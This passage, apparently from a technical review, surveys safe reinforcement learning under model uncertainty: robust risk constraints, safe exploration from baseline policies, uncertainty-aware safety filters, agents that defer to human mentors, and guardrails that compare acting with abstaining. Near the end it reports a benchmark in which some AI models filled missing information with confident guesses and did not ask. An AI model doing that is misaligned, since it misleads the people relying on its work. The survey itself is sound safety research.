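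Neither remedy helps against a catch-all hypothesis under which harm is certain even if the agent does nothing. Every policy's risk is at least the weight given to that hypothesis, no matter what the designer knows about the robot's power switch.

### When one unknown affects many steps

Rectangular sets allow a separate worst case at every step. In the earlier rinsing example, this gave a worst-case risk of 3.24 percent, although the true risk was at most 1 percent. If the designer knows that one parameter governs many steps, the worst cases can no longer all occur together.

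Shared parameters also let the agent pool its data. If 1,000 kinds of floor each have their own damage rate, showing that every rate is at most 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 safe trials per kind, or 3 million in total. If they all have the same rate, 3,000 trials are enough.

But sharing one value across steps doesn't stop risk from accumulating when that value is the worst at every step. A shared extra risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per step still gives a worst case of 9.5 percent over 1,000 steps. It would help to limit how often the model can depart from the nominal one, as in a class of sets named "lightning does not strike twice" in the lecture notes by Grand-Clément. If the extra risk could occur on at most 5 of the 1,000 steps, it would add only about 0.05 percent.

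*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) uses shared parameters to compare medical treatments. The method recommends several treatments at each visit so doctors and patients can choose among them. Whatever they choose over time, the expected loss compared with the best policy must stay below a limit in every plausible model.

The comparison has to use the same model for both sides. Suppose one treatment adds between 1 and 3 years of life, depending on the patient's future blood pressure, and another always adds 0.01 years less. A planner that bounds each treatment separately would compare the best case of the first with the worst case of the second and calculate a possible loss of 2.01 years. But the loss is 0.01 years under any single forecast of blood pressure.

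Song and Marrero tested the method on treatment for high blood pressure, where patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol are uncertain. They set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. About 32 million adults had more than one admissible treatment, and for 93.6 percent of them the method could guarantee at least one alternative within the limit. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their construction met the limit for only 0.2 percent. Their criterion is lost health rather than the probability of harm, but the result shows that a guarantee over a whole range of models can leave plenty of choice when the uncertainty has a known structure.

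### Unsure of both position and dynamics

The problem can become worse when an agent doesn't know its own state or how its actions change that state. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) gives the example of a wheeled robot that drifts off course. The robot may be wrong about where it is, or it may have a loose wheel. It needs to know how its wheels work to find out where it is, but it needs to know where it is to test the wheels.

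Banerjee and Goan argue that worst-case bounds can make a planner "dangerously optimistic" if it treats the two uncertainties as independent, or "paralyzingly conservative" if it combines the worst cases of both.

As an example of the second failure, suppose a robot starts on the center line of a corridor, and after 10 steps its sensor reads 10 cm left of center. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm, and a loose wheel may pull the robot sideways by up to 1 cm per step. If the planner takes each worst case separately, the robot may already be 20 cm to the left and may drift another 20 cm over the next 20 steps, for a total of 40 cm. But a robot that drifts at most 1 cm per step can't be more than 10 cm off center after 10 steps, so it can be at most 30 cm off after 20 more. If the wall is 35 cm from the center line, the planner would reject continuing, even though it is safe.

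Banerjee and Goan's experiment concerns the first failure. They trained a simulated two-legged walker under normal conditions, then hid some of its sensor readings, changed its dynamics, or did both. In one severe setting, hiding the readings reduced performance by 19 percent and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27 percent. Doing both reduced it by 77 percent, well above the 46 percent total of the separate losses.

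The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by a meaningful amount in only about 13 percent of the 120 configurations. This happened in 23 percent of configurations where the walker's actions took effect with a delay, compared with 9 percent without a delay. The experiment shows that adding up separate losses can underestimate the combined loss. It doesn't test whether combined worst-case bounds make every policy appear infeasible, because the walker had no safety constraint.

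Banerjee and Goan recommend structural knowledge as one remedy. An agent that knows which mechanisms stay the same everywhere, such as the laws of motion, has fewer unknowns to track. They also propose that a confused agent make diagnostic movements, with a risk limit that becomes stricter as the two uncertainties become harder to separate.

The stricter limit could defeat its own purpose, because diagnostic movements carry some risk too and the limit would be lowest when the agent most needs to make them. A robot that could identify its loose wheel with a short test drive might have to reject the drive as too risky. Banerjee and Goan acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to adjust the limit, and that a badly chosen rule could be too cautious or too permissive.

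### Letting the limit or the set vary

A designer who fixes both ε and the size of the set learns only whether any policy is feasible. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) describes two alternatives for a planner with a maximum acceptable cost. The planner can keep the radius at its minimum and look for the decision with the lowest risk level, or keep the risk level at its maximum and look for the decision that tolerates the largest radius. The paper proves that both versions allow the same decisions. It recommends maximizing the radius, which is usually easier to compute and did slightly better on new data.

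Suppose a policy has a nominal risk of 0.1 percent and the uncertainty set allows 24 percent of the probability to move. The lowest risk limit the policy can meet is then 24.1 percent. It could meet a limit of 1 percent only if the set allowed at most 0.9 percent to move. A designer can use these figures to compare policies that all fail the limit and to estimate roughly how much more the agent would have to learn.

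The uncertainty set can also adapt to experience. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *CoCoNav* that conservative uncertainty sets can leave a robot's planner with no solution in a crowd. Their system widens or narrows its error bounds so that, in the long run, they cover pedestrians' movements at a chosen rate. The planner first produces a route under constraints that it can violate for a penalty, so it always has a candidate. The system then checks the route and an emergency maneuver against the bounds before the robot moves. A route can still fail this check, and a correct long-run rate doesn't guarantee that the bounds cover pedestrians' movements at any particular moment.

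### Ignorance and danger

Under a robust constraint, infeasibility means only that for each policy, at least one model in the set predicts too much harm, and it may be a different model for each policy. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding that every policy is dangerous.

Suppose the cleaning robot has to treat a floor with one of two new solvents. It knows that one ruins every floor and the other is harmless, but not which is which. Using either solvent has a worst-case risk of 100 percent, so neither policy meets a risk limit below 100 percent. Yet in each possible model, one of the two policies is safe. The robot could find out which by testing one solvent on a spare tile.

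So and colleagues rely on a related asymmetry in their driving problem. Their simulated systems have no randomness, so if a policy stays safe under certain conditions, those conditions are manageable. If it fails, the conditions may be impossible or the policy may be poor. Their method therefore treats successes as conclusive and failures as provisional, and looks for the largest set of conditions that a single policy can handle. On difficult starting conditions in simulation, its policies were safe in over 50 percent more cases than those from the best existing method. But the policy receives the current conditions as an input, which an agent with an unknown model doesn't have. Excluding the worst snowstorms from the set also doesn't make them less likely.

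An infeasible verdict is sometimes correct. For example, no driver could keep a fast car on the road in the worst storm. More data can help distinguish such cases from those where the verdict is due only to uncertainty about the model. Cherukuri and Hota (2020) prove in *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that as samples accumulate and the radius of the ambiguity set shrinks at a suitable rate, the best solutions under the robust constraint approach those under the true distribution. One condition is that the true problem has some slack, so that a feasible decision can remain feasible after small changes. An infeasible verdict that persists as the radius approaches zero is therefore evidence of real danger. The theorem also assumes that independent samples from the true distribution keep arriving, but an agent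 that rejects every action may not collect any.

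## Whether learning can make a safe policy provable

An agent that can't approve any policy has a wide uncertainty set because it has little data. More data would shrink the set, but the agent has to act to collect data, and no action passes the safety constraint yet. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, note that such an agent can't certify any state as safe before its first measurement, so nothing constrains its first action. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, say that an agent that starts with no information about its environment can't ensure with high probability that it avoids violations.

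Safe exploration methods avoid this circularity by starting the agent with either a safe baseline policy, which satisfies the constraint with some margin, or an initial safe region, a set of states already known to be safe. Huang and colleagues argue that baselines are often available, because engineers have already deployed and verified a working controller or can train one to imitate human experts. If the cleaning robot's limit were a 5 percent risk of damage per floor, the familiar solvent, with its 1 percent risk, could serve as the baseline and leave a margin of 4 percentage points.

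### With and without a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed how much depends on this starting point. The agent repeats a task in fixed-length episodes and picks a new policy for each. Every policy should keep the expected total cost of an episode within a limit. With earlier algorithms, the total violation could grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

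If the agent knows a policy that is strictly below the limit, Liu and colleagues can guarantee zero violation throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent's regret, its total shortfall in reward against the best safe policy, still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, they can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

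As in the bound of Kalagarla and colleagues, episodes below the limit offset those above it. With a limit of 5 percent, ten episodes at 9 percent and forty at 4 percent give a total violation of zero. An agent could therefore exceed the limit early and cancel the excess in later episodes, even if the early damage is permanent.

A "zero violation" guarantee also covers only expected cost, and Murali and colleagues point out that this is not enough when a single violation can do damage.

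Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, agree that an agent must know a safe policy for the constraint always to hold. When they implemented the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, it was so pessimistic about costs that it kept choosing the baseline policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm also penalizes unfamiliar actions in the safety constraint, but it encourages exploration by adding a reward bonus for rarely tried actions and planning with the most favorable model that fits the data. It still guarantees zero violation, and it lowers the bound on regret by a factor of the square root of the number of states, which is 10 for 100 states. It also performed much better in simulations.

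Given a baseline, an agent may need little extra data to explore safely. Huang and colleagues study an agent that first explores without any reward and must later find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. They prove that this agent can explore without violating the safety constraint, and that it needs as many episodes as the best unconstrained methods, up to constant factors.

### Running the baseline until the data confirm it

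Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give a clear rule for when to leave the baseline. They start with a simple case in which each round is a single decision. Every policy has an unknown average reward and an unknown average safety score, and the score must be at least b. The agent has a baseline whose score is at least b + ξ, where ξ is the safety margin. Each round goes as follows:

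1. The agent estimates every policy's reward and safety score from its data, with an error bound that is wider for less familiar actions.
2. For the reward, it uses an optimistic estimate, which makes unfamiliar policies attractive.
3. For the safety score, it uses a pessimistic estimate, and a policy passes only if this estimate is at least b.
4. If the error bound on the baseline's own safety score is more than half the margin, the agent runs the baseline.
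5. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass.

The fourth step is necessary because the third may leave the agent with no policy to choose. Early in learning, the error bounds are so wide that even the baseline, which the agent has been told is safe, can fail the pessimistic test.

If the error bound is at most ξ/2, half the margin, at least one policy passes. The estimated score may be too low by one error bound, and the pessimistic estimate subtracts another, so the pessimistic score is at most ξ below the true one. The baseline's true score is at least b + ξ, so its pessimistic score is at least b and it passes.

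From then on, the agent can depart from the baseline gradually. Suppose the risk limit is 5 percent, and the pessimistic risk estimates are 3 percent for the baseline and 11 percent for a less familiar policy. The less familiar policy exceeds the limit by itself, but an agent that chooses it at random a quarter of the time and otherwise follows the baseline has a pessimistic risk of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 11 = 5 percent, which meets the limit. Kitamura and colleagues use mixtures like this in their proof that the cautious choice doesn't sacrifice too much reward.

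### The price of a thin margin

The number of baseline runs has an upper bound. For Markov decision processes, this bound grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so the share of episodes spent on the baseline tends to zero. Going from a thousand episodes to a million at most doubles the bound. The bound also grows with 1/ξ², so halving the margin ξ quadruples it. The bound for single decisions contains a further logarithmic factor.

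The inverse square has the same cause as in the earlier sample counts. To estimate its baseline's damage rate to within half the margin with 95 percent confidence, the robot needs, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,700 floors for a margin of 4 percentage points, 15,000 for a margin of 2, and 240,000 for a margin of 0.5. When the permitted risk is 0.1 percent, the margin can't exceed 0.1 percentage points, so the baseline phase may be very long. Kitamura and colleagues note that the inverse-square term in the regret is unavoidable.

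Large problems also need an efficient way to search for the best policy that passes. Kitamura and colleagues score each action by its optimistic reward plus a weight times its pessimistic safety value, and favor actions with high scores. A larger weight puts more emphasis on safety. The algorithm repeatedly halves a range of weights to find the smallest one whose policy passes, and runs the baseline if even the largest weight fails. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, provided that the transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action. In simulations, the algorithm never violated the constraint, but an earlier algorithm for the same class of problems did. The method handles only one constraint, because several constraints would need several weights and the halving search would no longer work.

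### A limit that renews itself

Like a limit on each action, a limit on each episode doesn't cap the risk of a whole run. Suppose the robot treats one floor per episode with a risk limit of 1 percent, and its baseline is the null action, which damages nothing. The worst-case risk of the new solvent is 100 percent. If the robot chooses at random and uses the solvent with a probability of 1 percent, the worst-case risk of the episode is 1 percent, so the policy meets the limit.

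Over 100 such episodes, the robot has a 63 percent chance of trying the solvent at least once. If the solvent is harmful, the first trial damages a floor, even though every episode stayed within its limit.

That may be acceptable for one floor, but not for a harm that nobody can repair. A designer who cares about the whole run has to set the limit for all of it, which leaves a total probability of 1 percent for the experiment. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would not allow the experiment, because it evaluates the action the agent proposes after the coin toss.

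### One policy for many sampled worlds

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so its states can't all be listed in a table. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the robot's motion by an unknown function plus random noise. They draw a finite number of possible motion functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A policy passes only if its expected cost is below a slightly tightened limit under every sampled function. After each episode, the algorithm trims the samples to fit the new data, which makes the test easier to pass.

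The guarantee requires at least one sample to be close to the true function. If each sample has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, about 300 samples give 95 percent confidence. But the same sample has to be close in every coordinate of the state, so with a 1 percent chance for each of three coordinates, the number rises to about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, though the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

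To make the agent explore, they also require each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty under the current model, instead of using the more usual bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Learning stops when no policy that passes the safety test can meet this requirement, because the agent then has little left to learn from safe policies.

The proof assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the motion functions the agent considers possible at the start. If the range of possible functions is wide enough, no such policy exists. The theory therefore explains how an agent can extend a collection of provably safe policies, but someone else has to supply the first one.

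It also limits how far the collection can grow. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a legged robot is stable when it walks and when it runs, but falls at every speed in between. If it starts by walking, it may never be able to prove that running is safe.

Vignola and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. In five training runs on each task, the method satisfied the constraint in every episode and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average predicted motion violated it in both tasks.

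They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tires, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car learned first from recorded drives and then on the track. In three training runs, it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only an average cost estimate had higher costs. The car used a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process, so this test supports the general approach but not the theorem. The recorded drives also provided much of what the initial assumption would otherwise have to provide.

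### When neither the region nor the model can grow

A larger safe region lets an agent collect more data to improve its model, and a better model lets it prove that more states and actions are safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this process ends.

In their setting, nothing is random, but the agent knows only a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the possible next states occur. Their method alternates between two steps:

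1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore the whole zone, record the true next states, and use them to rule out possibilities elsewhere.

The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The process ends at an equilibrium in which neither can improve the other.

The second step requires data from inside the zone to reduce the uncertainty outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow otherwise. Data can do this only if the environment has some form of continuity, so they assume a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the states resulting from two state-action pairs are at most L times as far apart as the pairs themselves.

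Their first test is a point that moves along a line, with 1,271 combinations of position and speed. The agent has to keep both within fixed ranges. At the start, it knows the next state to within a distance of 2, except at 13 combinations near the center, where it knows the exact result of gentle accelerations. The true value of L is 1.73. Small changes in this prior knowledge had very different effects:

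| Change in prior knowledge | Rounds until equilibrium | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100% |
| Initial error of up to 10 instead of 2 | 11 | 100% |
| Exact knowledge at 5 combinations instead of 13 | 2 | 0.44% |
| Assumed L of 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Assumed L of 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |

In this test, the agent could recover from great uncertainty about most of the world if it knew enough about a small part of it. With slightly less initial knowledge, it stopped almost at once, with no gradual decline between the two outcomes to warn a designer. An agent that stops at 1 percent of the zone can't tell whether the rest is dangerous or just not proven safe.

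Results on other tasks were mixed. For a pendulum, the process stopped at 52 percent of the true zone when the initial error was 3, and at 10 percent when it was 4. In a task with a vehicle and an obstacle, it found 96 percent. Part of the shortfall may come from the second step, which Yang and colleagues can only approximate because the exact version involves an NP-hard problem.

Designers rarely know L exactly. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the method finds a useful zone, but never going below the true value. This advice is hard to follow because the designer doesn't know the true value. Designers who want a useful result have a reason to keep lowering the estimate, and an estimate that is too low can make an unsafe zone look safe.

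### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Another approach leaves the safe region as it is and uses a safety filter, a program that monitors an agent's actions and replaces those that would lead to failure. For a robot with cameras, the filter can use a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short description and predicts how that description will change. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call this a latent safety filter, after the model's internal, or latent, description.

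A learned world model can make confident but wrong predictions about events that were missing from its training data. Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that drives toward a forbidden area it never entered in training. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place as soon as it enters the area, so a filter that relies on the model does not detect the danger.

They therefore count high epistemic uncertainty as a failure in itself. They train several networks to predict the model's next description and measure how much the predictions disagree, after removing the randomness that each network expects. Disagreement above a threshold counts as a failure. The filter then calculates whether the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure, and takes over before a failure becomes unavoidable.

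In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Avoids all uncertainty, including randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

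The filter that avoided epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the one that ignored it, and also raised the success rate. The filter that also avoided ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty had a practical benefit here, although one failure in five remained.

Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it down. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. Their filter prevented more of the collapses than the one that ignored uncertainty.

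Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control an error rate. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognize an unfamiliar situation, and failing to recognize one is more dangerous. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the whole system, and that the robot must start in a familiar, safe state.

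The filter also stops the robot from learning, because it steers the robot away from uncertain states and keeps it within the experience it already has. Someone has to collect new data in another way. Vignola and colleagues, by contrast, require their agent to pass through uncertain states. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the uncertainty measure to guide safe exploration.

### Baselines in a new setting

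All these methods work best in a world that stays the same while the agent learns about it. A baseline's safety record comes from particular conditions. Suppose the familiar solvent's damage rate of 1 percent was measured in dry buildings, and the rate in humid ones is 8 percent, which exceeds the robot's 5 percent limit. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues takes the baseline's safety margin as given and runs the baseline when data are scarce, so in an unfamiliar humid building it would run an unsafe policy.

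Their proof also assumes that every episode starts from the same state. They say that extending the proof to start states chosen by an adversary is difficult, because the bound on the number of baseline runs depends on the fixed start state. An agent in an open-ended world seldom starts from the same situation twice. If each new situation made the baseline's safety uncertain again, baseline runs might never become rare.

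A null action has the same weakness. A cleaning robot can safely switch itself off in an empty hallway, but not in front of a fire exit.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Learning in episodes assumes that someone can restore the starting conditions. Vignola and colleagues list this as a limitation because people have to reset a real robot by hand. Yang and colleagues assume that the agent can begin an exploration run in any state. Neither assumption holds after an action that permanently changes the world.

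Murali and colleagues address part of this problem. Their agent explores a grid and can measure a cell's safety only by visiting it. It starts from a few safe cells and uses a known Lipschitz constant to judge whether neighboring cells are safe. A new cell counts as safe only if the agent can reach it from the safe region and return through cells that are also safe. A rover therefore won't enter a crater that is safe inside but too steep to leave. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the method had no violations. It found nearly three times as many safe cells as a method based on Gaussian processes and needed much less computing time.

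This works because the agent already knows where each move leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe. An agent without that knowledge doesn't know whether it can return from a move, and if it requires proof that it can, it may never leave its starting region.

The requirement can also be too strict, because many useful actions are irreversible. A robot that uses up solvent can't return to a state with a full bottle. A designer would have to decide which changes matter and leave the others, such as the solvent level, out of the state. If the designer leaves out something important, the agent may treat a permanent loss as reversible.

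### States that resemble nothing seen before

The proof by Yang and colleagues applies most directly to novelty. Data from inside the safe region are useful outside it only if something connects the two. Yang and colleagues use a distance between states, as do Murali and colleagues. Kitamura and colleagues use known features, and Vignola and colleagues use an assumption about how smooth the motion function is.

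For a robot that has cleaned only stone floors, a slightly rougher stone floor is close to its experience. The distance to a carpet, or to a floor with a sleeping cat on it, is much less clear, and the designer has to define it before the robot meets them. If the definition puts the carpet far away, the Lipschitz bound allows almost any outcome, so the robot must not touch it. If it puts the carpet close to stone, perhaps because both are flat and gray, the robot may approve the solvent using a proof based on a false assumption.

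Measuring disagreement between neural networks doesn't remove this problem, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation their measure classifies as familiar.

When the agent does recognize that a state is new, it faces the original circular problem, since its data don't cover the state and it can't safely collect any that do. The evidence then has to come from another source, such as a simulator, another robot's records or a human mentor.

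## What an agent should do when no policy passes

When every policy fails the safety constraint, the agent still does something, because doing nothing is also a policy. The designer has to choose this fallback in advance. The agent can stop, ask for help, compare its options with doing nothing, take the option with the smallest worst-case risk, or use a looser constraint.

### Stopping

The simplest rule is to take the null action. It needs no further calculation and works well when waiting is harmless. In the exploding bandit, Bengio and colleagues ended the episode whenever the guardrail rejected every arm, and the agent lost only the rewards it could still have earned. Similarly, a cleaning robot that stops in an empty hallway loses little besides cleaning time.

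The rule that an agent should stop when no policy passes fails if stopping is dangerous. Whether stopping is dangerous can change during a task. Suppose a solvent ruins the floor unless a robot rinses it off within ten minutes. Stopping is safe before the robot applies the solvent and after it rinses the floor, but stopping in between will damage the floor. The designer can make the robot check before it starts that it will be able to finish, while stopping is still safe. This check doesn't help when the danger comes from outside, such as a gust that hits a drone in flight. The drone needs another fallback, such as a safe baseline policy for landing.

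Stopping can also cause trouble across a fleet, because robots with the same model and the same constraint will tend to stop in the same situations. If a thousand hospital delivery robots halted on the same morning, patients could go without medicine, whereas a single robot halted in a corridor would be a nuisance.

### Asking a mentor

Sometimes the agent can't find a safe action without outside help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

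*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand such decisions to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a level β, such as 95 percent. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward in any of these models and follows the policy with the highest rating. This set of models resembles the guardrail's cautious set, but there is no separate harm event, so a catastrophe affects the agent's choice only because some model predicts zero reward afterward.

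Possible rewards run from 0 to 1, and the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The agent defers to the mentor in two situations:

- Every policy has a worst-case value of zero. This is the agent's version of having no policy that passes.
- The mentor might do much better. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

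Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can do strictly better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of one half, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The main safety result covers any event that a computer can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

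The proof uses a copy of the true model, identical except that reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then both models make the same predictions, so any evidence against the copy is equally evidence against the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy, or defers if there is none.

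The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, keeping the probability below 5 percent requires 1 − β to be at most 5 in 100 million.

### What a mentor can and can't provide

By the same argument, the agent also avoids new actions that are harmless. A robot that has never cleaned a carpet has to consider a model in which cleaning one ends all reward, so it leaves the first carpet to the mentor. Once the mentor has cleaned one and rewards have continued, the data rule out that model. The theorem also covers only events that have not yet happened, so once the mentor has damaged a floor, it no longer covers floor damage by the agent.

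The mentor has to avoid catastrophes but doesn't have to recognize them in advance. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over methods in which a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. A supervisor might not see where a complicated plan leads, but would never carry out that plan by accident.

As stated, the agent requires far too much computation to run. It needs a posterior over an enormous class of possible programs, and Cohen and Hutter's algorithm plans by listing every possible future up to a horizon. With 100 combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ futures for just 20 steps. The performance results are only asymptotic, so they don't bound how long the agent needs to match its mentor.

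*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler successor. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new plan and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.9. A new plan that would either earn 1 or lose 99 is worth trying only if the probability of the loss is below 0.1 percent. The possible loss works much like a risk limit, although the agent only maximizes ordinary expected reward.

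This agent defers to a mentor whenever its best expected value is −1 or below, and also at random times to learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the random handovers become less frequent only slowly. If each step's reward counts 90 percent as much as the previous one's, a mentor is still in control under their schedule about 19 percent of the time after a million steps, and 3 percent after a billion. The theory also relies on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

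Plaut and colleagues avoid such a prior by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Their agent asks the mentor for help when a state is far from any it has seen. Both its total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are irreversible and no state ever recurs. However, the bound on the shortfall weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a state grows. Under that bound, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

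Some such assumption is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable in a setting without catastrophes.

An agent also has to notice that it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 300 programming and database tasks with essential information removed or obscured, and gave them a tool for asking about it. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to judge when to ask. Some rarely asked and filled the gaps with confident guesses, while others asked broad questions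 that missed the point. Training a smaller model improved both its questions and its success rate. The missing information concerned instructions, not dangers, but a model that guesses when a requirement is unclear might also do so when a risk is unclear.

### Comparing an action with abstaining

A mentor may be unavailable or may respond too slowly, for example when a gust hits a drone. The agent can then compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail for a question-answering system. A trained predictor estimates one probability of a harm event if the system releases an answer and another if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system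 withholds it.

Suppose abstaining carries a 1 percent risk of harm and acting carries a 1.1 percent risk. An absolute limit of 0.5 percent rejects both, so no policy passes. The log-odds of harm are about −4.595 for abstaining and −4.499 for acting, a difference of 0.096. A threshold of 0.2 on this difference therefore allows the action.

The same threshold permits a much larger increase in risk in dangerous surroundings than in safe ones. A rise of 0.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.22. Acting can therefore add only about 0.2 in a million when abstaining carries a risk of one in a million, but almost 5 percentage points when abstaining carries a 50 percent risk.

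When the agent is unsure of the model, the result also depends on the order of the calculation. Take two equally likely models and two possible actions:

| | Risk in the first model | Risk in the second model | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% |
| Action X | 0.11% | 11% | 5.56% |
| Action Y | 1.1% | 10% | 5.55% |

A planner that bounds each risk separately would compare the highest risk of acting with the lowest risk of abstaining. For X, these are 11 percent and 0.1 percent, an increase of 4.8 in log-odds, and the increase for Y is almost as large. The planner would reject both actions, mostly because the background risk is uncertain.

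Comparing the averages has the opposite fault. Both actions pass because each raises the average log-odds by about 0.10, even though Y makes harm 11 times as likely in the first model. That increase has little effect on the average because the background risk in the second model is high. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues compares posterior averages, so it could have this fault.

Comparing acting with abstaining inside each model avoids both problems. X passes because it raises the log-odds by at most 0.11 in either model, while Y fails because it raises them by 2.4 in the first model. Ignorance about the background risk cancels out because it affects both sides equally, as it did when Song and Marrero compared medical treatments under a single forecast.

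This comparison also removes one cause of infeasibility, the catch-all hypothesis that harm is certain whatever the agent does. Acting adds no risk under that hypothesis, so it no longer rules out any policy. The comparison doesn't help with a hypothesis under which harm is certain only if the agent acts. For example, a robot with an untested solvent can't rule out that using it will cause harm, so a worst-case comparison would still reject the solvent.

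### Small increases that add up

Each comparison starts from the situation earlier actions have created. Suppose the risk is 1 percent at the start and each permitted action raises the log-odds by just under 0.2. After 10 such actions the risk is about 7 percent, and after 23 it is about 50 percent, even though every action passed. An agent could also make abstaining dangerous, for example by starting a job it can't safely interrupt, which would make the next action look better by comparison.

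Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment, which they compare with a policy of withholding every answer from the start. They acknowledge that a system can pass every individual check and still exceed this threshold, so they suggest dividing a fixed budget among the answers. If the increases add up, a total budget of 0.2 over 100 answers allows 0.002 for each, and an initial risk of 1 percent can rise to at most 1.22 percent. A real system would need its own proof of how the increases combine.

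They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Where abstaining carries its own risk, they say the threshold needs a separate analysis and the agent needs a conservative default action or policy. Even with this comparison, then, the designer still has to work out which fallback is safe.

### Choosing the least bad policy

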